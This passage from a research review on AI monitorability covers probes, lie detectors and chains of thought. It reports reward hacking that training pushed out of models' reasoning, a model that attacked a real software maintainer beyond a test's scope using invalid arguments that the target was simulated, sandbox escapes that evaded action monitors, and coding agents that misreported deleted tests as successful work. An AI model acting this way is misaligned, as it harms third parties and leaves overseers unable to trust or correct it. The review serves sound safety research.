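On TriviaQA, the predictor that used the text beat the direction for five of the six models. But it lost much more of its accuracy than the direction did on the other factual questions, so a high score on the training benchmark was a poor guide to transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that this predictor relied on features of the wording that indicated difficulty in TriviaQA but not in the other questions.

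The direction seems to measure something like confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions scored even lower than the ones the models tried and got wrong. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest.

In mathematics, the direction worked well on sums such as 5 plus 2 but scored close to chance on GSM8K, where a model has to turn a short story into several calculations. 160 training examples were enough to find a fairly robust direction for the factual sets, but the GSM8K score stayed near chance however many trivia questions the researchers used for training.

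Probes trained and tested on the same dataset predicted success reasonably well, so the models' internal states did contain some information about success on GSM8K, but it lay along a different direction. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, except those for cities and notable people.

The experiment is limited evidence about reasoning in general, for two reasons. The models solved only 10.7–44.3% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they wrote out few steps before answering. The probe also read the models' internal state before they had calculated anything, when a later mistake might not yet have been predictable. QueRE's follow-up questions come after the answer, so it could still transfer where these probes failed.

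The good results on factual questions also contrast with those of Sam and colleagues, whose classifier on internal states did no better than chance when trained on one factual dataset and tested on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a difference of averages instead of fitting thousands of weights, chose the best layer for each model, and trained on almost 50,000 varied trivia questions. Transfer thus seems to depend heavily on how researchers train the probe.

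### One correctness direction or several

If a single direction in a model's internal states marked correct answers in every subject, developers could find it once and use it for all of them. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in states recorded after a model read a question and a proposed answer. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one, then averaged the differences.

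*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, a revised and retitled version of the paper, reports that directions from knowledge benchmarks are similar to one another, while the direction from TruthfulQA is nearly perpendicular to them. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. A predictor trained on ordinary exam questions may therefore be of little use for detecting popular falsehoods.

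The first version made stronger claims. It reported that the directions for science questions (ARC-Challenge), high-school biology (from MMLU) and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular to each other in two of three small models. It also reported that choosing answers by their position along a direction was much more accurate than choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, by up to 52 percentage points on TruthfulQA. The new title suggests the opposite, so those gains are not a sound basis for expecting a model's internal states to outperform its outputs.

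Results in the first version already suggested that the science and biology directions had something in common. The direction from ARC-Challenge improved the choice of answers on MMLU subjects by 6–20 points over the model's own probabilities, although the cosine similarity between the directions was below 0.15. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A value of 0.15 would therefore be well above chance and could be enough for some transfer, so testing a direction on the new task is more informative than measuring the angle.

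### Lie detectors on new data

Lie detectors have the same problem, most clearly in their false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to flag deceptive responses during a model's training so that a more careful reviewer could check them. In their main dataset, DolusChat, an assistant has sensitive facts that it can disclose or hide. In one example, an activist asks how plans for a protest are going, and the assistant has information that the target company obtained the activist's personal data.

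Probes trained on DolusChat separated its deceptive responses from truthful ones with an AUROC above 0.98. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, they flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses in models with more than a billion parameters. Probes trained on MASK, a different set of prompts that pressure a model to lie, still caught most lies on DolusChat, but they flagged over 30% of truthful responses from Qwen models. They flagged a smaller share from Llama models, though still more than the probes trained on DolusChat did.

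Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive and the detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags 3% of the truthful responses, that adds 27 false alarms, and about three-quarters of the flagged responses are deceptive. If it flags 30% of the truthful responses, that adds 270 false alarms, and only a quarter of the flagged responses are deceptive.

The probes became less reliable when the responses came from a different author, even on the same task. The original examples were short responses from people and leading commercial models. At thresholds that caught nearly all lies, probes trained on these examples also flagged more than half of Llama 8B's own truthful responses as lies. A detector that does very well on prepared examples may therefore fail on the text a model produces in use.

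Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried adding a prepared follow-up about truthfulness to the conversation before applying the probe to the model's state. The effect on AUROC was mixed and depended on the dataset and on whether the model was a Llama or a Qwen. A follow-up that improves a detector in one setting, like the detector itself, may therefore not work as well in another.

### A test that would settle transfer between reasoning tasks

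None of these results shows whether follow-up answers that reveal errors in mathematics also reveal errors in programming or logic. An experiment could settle this if it had the following features:

- **The same models on every task.** Moran and Whiting computed a matrix of transfer between benchmarks for their classifiers of reasoning text. But their representative model was GPT-4o for MATH and Llama 3.1 70B for SciCode, so a move from one to the other changes the model as well as the task.
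- **Answers that software can mark.** Programs can run against hidden tests, and mathematics and logic problems can have a single permitted form of answer. A predictor could then gain little from recognising wordy answers.
- **A complete separation of tasks.** Researchers would train on all the tasks except one and test on the one left out. They would fix the follow-up questions and every setting beforehand, without looking at marked answers from the test task. They would repeat this with a whole model family left out, and then with both.
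- **Several attempts at each question.** These would control for the difficulty of the problem.

The transferred predictor should beat the model's own answer when asked once how confident it is, a predictor that sees only the problem, and other models' success rate on that problem. It should also perform nearly as well as a predictor trained on the target task.

Each test would need many wrong answers as well as many correct ones. If a predictor's true AUROC is 0.70, an estimate from 50 correct and 50 wrong answers will typically be off by about 0.05, which is as large as most of QueRE's leads after transfer. With 500 of each, the typical error falls below 0.02.

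For GPT-4o-mini on programming, QueRE scored 0.792 when trained on that benchmark, and the single question about correctness scored 0.522. If QueRE trained on mathematics and logic reached 0.75 on programs and also beat the other comparisons, developers could reasonably use it on a new reasoning task before anyone had marked answers. If it scored about 0.52, they would need marked programs to train a new predictor. The recalibration that worked for Xiao and colleagues could not improve the old predictor's score, because it changes the forecasts without changing their order.

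## Observations from training and deployment

Developers can sometimes learn why a model's reasoning text is informative or uninformative by tracking how the text changes during training. A test on the finished model can't show the reason. Google published an example of such tracking in October 2026.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that only stores the expected test results. Developers often penalise it. In one small training run at Google, which was not part of any released model, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well. Google described the run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, quotes the results:

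- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who only searched the reasoning for such words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, but judging by the solutions, it had risen by a quarter.

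The change also makes reasoning that doesn't mention hacking weaker evidence that a solution isn't a hack. Suppose 200 of 1,000 solutions are hacks at the start of training, and the reasoning mentions hacking only when the solution is a hack. About 22 hacks go unmentioned, so a solution with no mention of hacking has a 3% chance of being a hack. If hacks rise by 26% to 252, about 92 go unmentioned, and the chance rises to 11%.

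Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, including reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. If training also penalizes reasoning that mentions a hack, the model can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it, and the second option keeps the reward for the hack. Two models could therefore write similar reasoning with no mention of hacking, one because it did the task properly and the other because it was trained to leave the hack out. A reader needs to know what the developer rewarded or penalized to judge how much a chain of thought reveals.

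Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise in hacking, which could have happened without the penalty. There was only one small run of each kind, so chance differences between them could also have affected the figures.

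OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models, but concluded that it probably didn't substantially affect how much the models' reasoning revealed. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake raised. The two companies' results are compatible, because the effect probably depends on the size of the penalty and how much of the training it affects.

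A model's reasoning can become less revealing even when nobody penalises it. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, a controlled study from November 2026, trained models to adopt personas that a developer might want. The training included nothing about concealment, but monitors still learned less from the models' reasoning. Prompting the models to be transparent helped.

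By contrast, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training that rewarded informative reasoning helped monitors, whether or not the model's reasoning had degraded. It is unknown whether the gains would survive further training. The paper distinguishes reasoning that omits the relevant facts from reasoning that is hard to read and reasoning that is clear but misjudged by the monitor. The silent hacks in Google's run were omissions, so a more capable monitor reading the same text would not necessarily have found them.

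### A follow-up answer that did not predict conduct

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test allowed internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept.

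The model had described the people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary so that it doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then used each edited summary in two ways:

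1. They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results so that nothing reached the real internet.
2. They asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four edits on average, the model more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

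Taken as a forecast, these answers suggested that the model would stop, but it attacked every time. They held no usable information about its conduct under these conditions, because an observer who always predicted an attack would have been right without them.

A direct order had much more effect than the facts did. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. That rate is still worrying for an explicit prohibition, but developers would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

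The model's answers about harm were correct, unlike the false explanation about carrying the 1. The researchers asked whether an attack would do harm, not whether the model would carry one out. The model may also not have considered harm while it worked. Across the models that attacked, possible harm to real people or systems came up in the reasoning in only 11–57% of attacking runs. A direct question may therefore have prompted a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made, whereas a confession concerns something the model has already done.

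Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning showed more suspicion that the situation was a test. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

The models' reasons were also unreliable. Mythos 5 argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file did not show whether the maintainer was human. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Every such argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which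 would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably caused by training to complete tasks. Their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had no access to the details of that training.

Such reasoning is a problem for monitors as well as people. A monitor that relies on the model's claim that a target is simulated may classify an attack as harmless. The text reveals what the model is doing, but the justification makes it look acceptable.

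### Control over reasoning text

One reason to trust a chain of thought is that models have had difficulty controlling it, even when asked to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, presents evidence of this. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lower case. They scored each model on the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction.

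The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger open models had somewhat more control, but all the models tested for the effect of reasoning length had less control when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI concluded that control over reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, and promised to report it for future models.

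In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that accompanies the model's release, OpenAI compared reasoning chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Comparing chains of similar length is important because control falls as reasoning gets longer, and Astra tends to write less than earlier models. But because Astra writes less, its chains in this range may have come from harder problems.

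The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have changed. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The earlier fall in control occurred in a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics, so that result may not apply to much larger models with broader training.

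The low scores in March may partly reflect which models OpenAI tested and how it tested them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any model current in October, which nobody had noticed because the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) warns that limitations in existing benchmarks can make low scores too reassuring.

The tests measure whether a model can follow an explicit instruction about its reasoning, so a high score doesn't show that it would alter its reasoning without one or that it misleads its readers. In UK AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The March argument was that models unable to shape their reasoning when asked were unlikely to do so to deceive a monitor. For Astra, that argument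 is no longer very reassuring, so confidence in the text has to rest on other evidence.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Reasoning text is also less useful when a model doesn't need to write it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

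One test measures how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. Difficulty is rated by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests solved only problems rated at 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports the finding with a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought is probably 15–40 minutes, but possibly as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra reached that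 level several years early.

Wang and colleagues link this ability to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. It is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without text, as do some changes to a model's architecture. If this continues, ordinary progress in prediction will make chains of thought less necessary even if no developer tries to hide anything. Wang and colleagues caution that unwritten reasoning and control over the text are both imperfect proxies for monitorability.

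These results help clarify conflicting reports about Astra. In September 2026, the technology news site TNW (2026) described reports that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text and that OpenAI may have deliberately limited that visibility to improve performance. OpenAI had not confirmed the second claim. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

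Every language model does some of its reasoning outside the text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. The tests show that Astra can do far more of this than earlier models, which supports the first claim well, but they do not show why. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that Astra reuses its layers for each token, as the looped model in Kirin's study did, and so gets more steps of calculation without writing any. Better prediction could also explain part of the increase, and an outsider can't separate the two effects.

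A model that can reason without text may still write out informative reasoning. When OpenAI gave Astra additional mathematics problems alongside its main task, a monitor that could read both the reasoning and the actions always detected the extra work. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier. The result still fits Dhoot's finding that models write out the working for hints that require calculation. But as models become able to solve harder problems without text, fewer tasks will require them to write out their working.

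Monitoring a model's actions can only partly make up for losing a readable chain of thought. OpenAI found with earlier models that monitors did far worse with actions and outputs alone than with the chain of thought, and that longer chains were easier to monitor. UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped without an alert in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The tested version of the model had its safeguards switched off.

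### Statements in system cards

System cards are often the only place where outsiders can learn how a developer judges its own model's reasoning, and different cards report different measures. Anthropic had no viable test of faithfulness for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, so the missing score does not show whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

The Astra card instead reports monitorability, or what an observer can detect. OpenAI writes that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The card also includes an independent review by UK AISI. According to the technology site The Stack, the review found that Astra has more control than earlier models over what it writes in its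 reasoning, and that it can manage without written reasoning on much more difficult problems.

Monitorability and faithfulness have to be measured separately, since reasoning that is easy to monitor can still be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report an indicator for each of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The earliest condition to fail would show where the problem began. Such reports would be more useful than a single score, because a bad score could result from either uninformative reasoning or a poor monitor.

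### Missing control groups

Comparing successive models can't show what changed their reasoning, because developers change the data, size, architecture and rewards at the same time. To isolate one cause, they would have to train versions of a model that differ in only one respect, and train several of each to allow for chance. This is very expensive for the largest models, so the best evidence about causes comes from small ones, such as those in Google's two runs.

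The same difficulty affects evidence that newer models behave better. In 100 simulated scenarios based on the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. The researchers had no version of the newer model without this suspicion, so they could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

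Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the test's purpose, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. It may have suspected this during the runs without writing it down, or it may have worked out the answer only when asked. The two figures alone are not enough to tell which.

Records of ordinary use avoid artificial scenarios but have no control group. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents and found that in about 2% of them the agent severely misrepresented how successful its work had been. In one example, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests successfully. Its reasoning was much more informative than its report to the user, as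 is also the case in hint tests.

However, that example was easy to identify because the agent had written down what it did and the deleted test was visible in the code. An agent that misjudged its own work, or never mentioned a shortcut that left no obvious trace, might not have been counted. The 2% is therefore a rate of detected cases. A later model with a rate of 1% might be more honest, or investigators might be detecting a smaller share of its cases from its reasoning. To find out which, they would need to test their method on sessions where they already knew what the agent had done, and measure how many of the known cases it found for each model.
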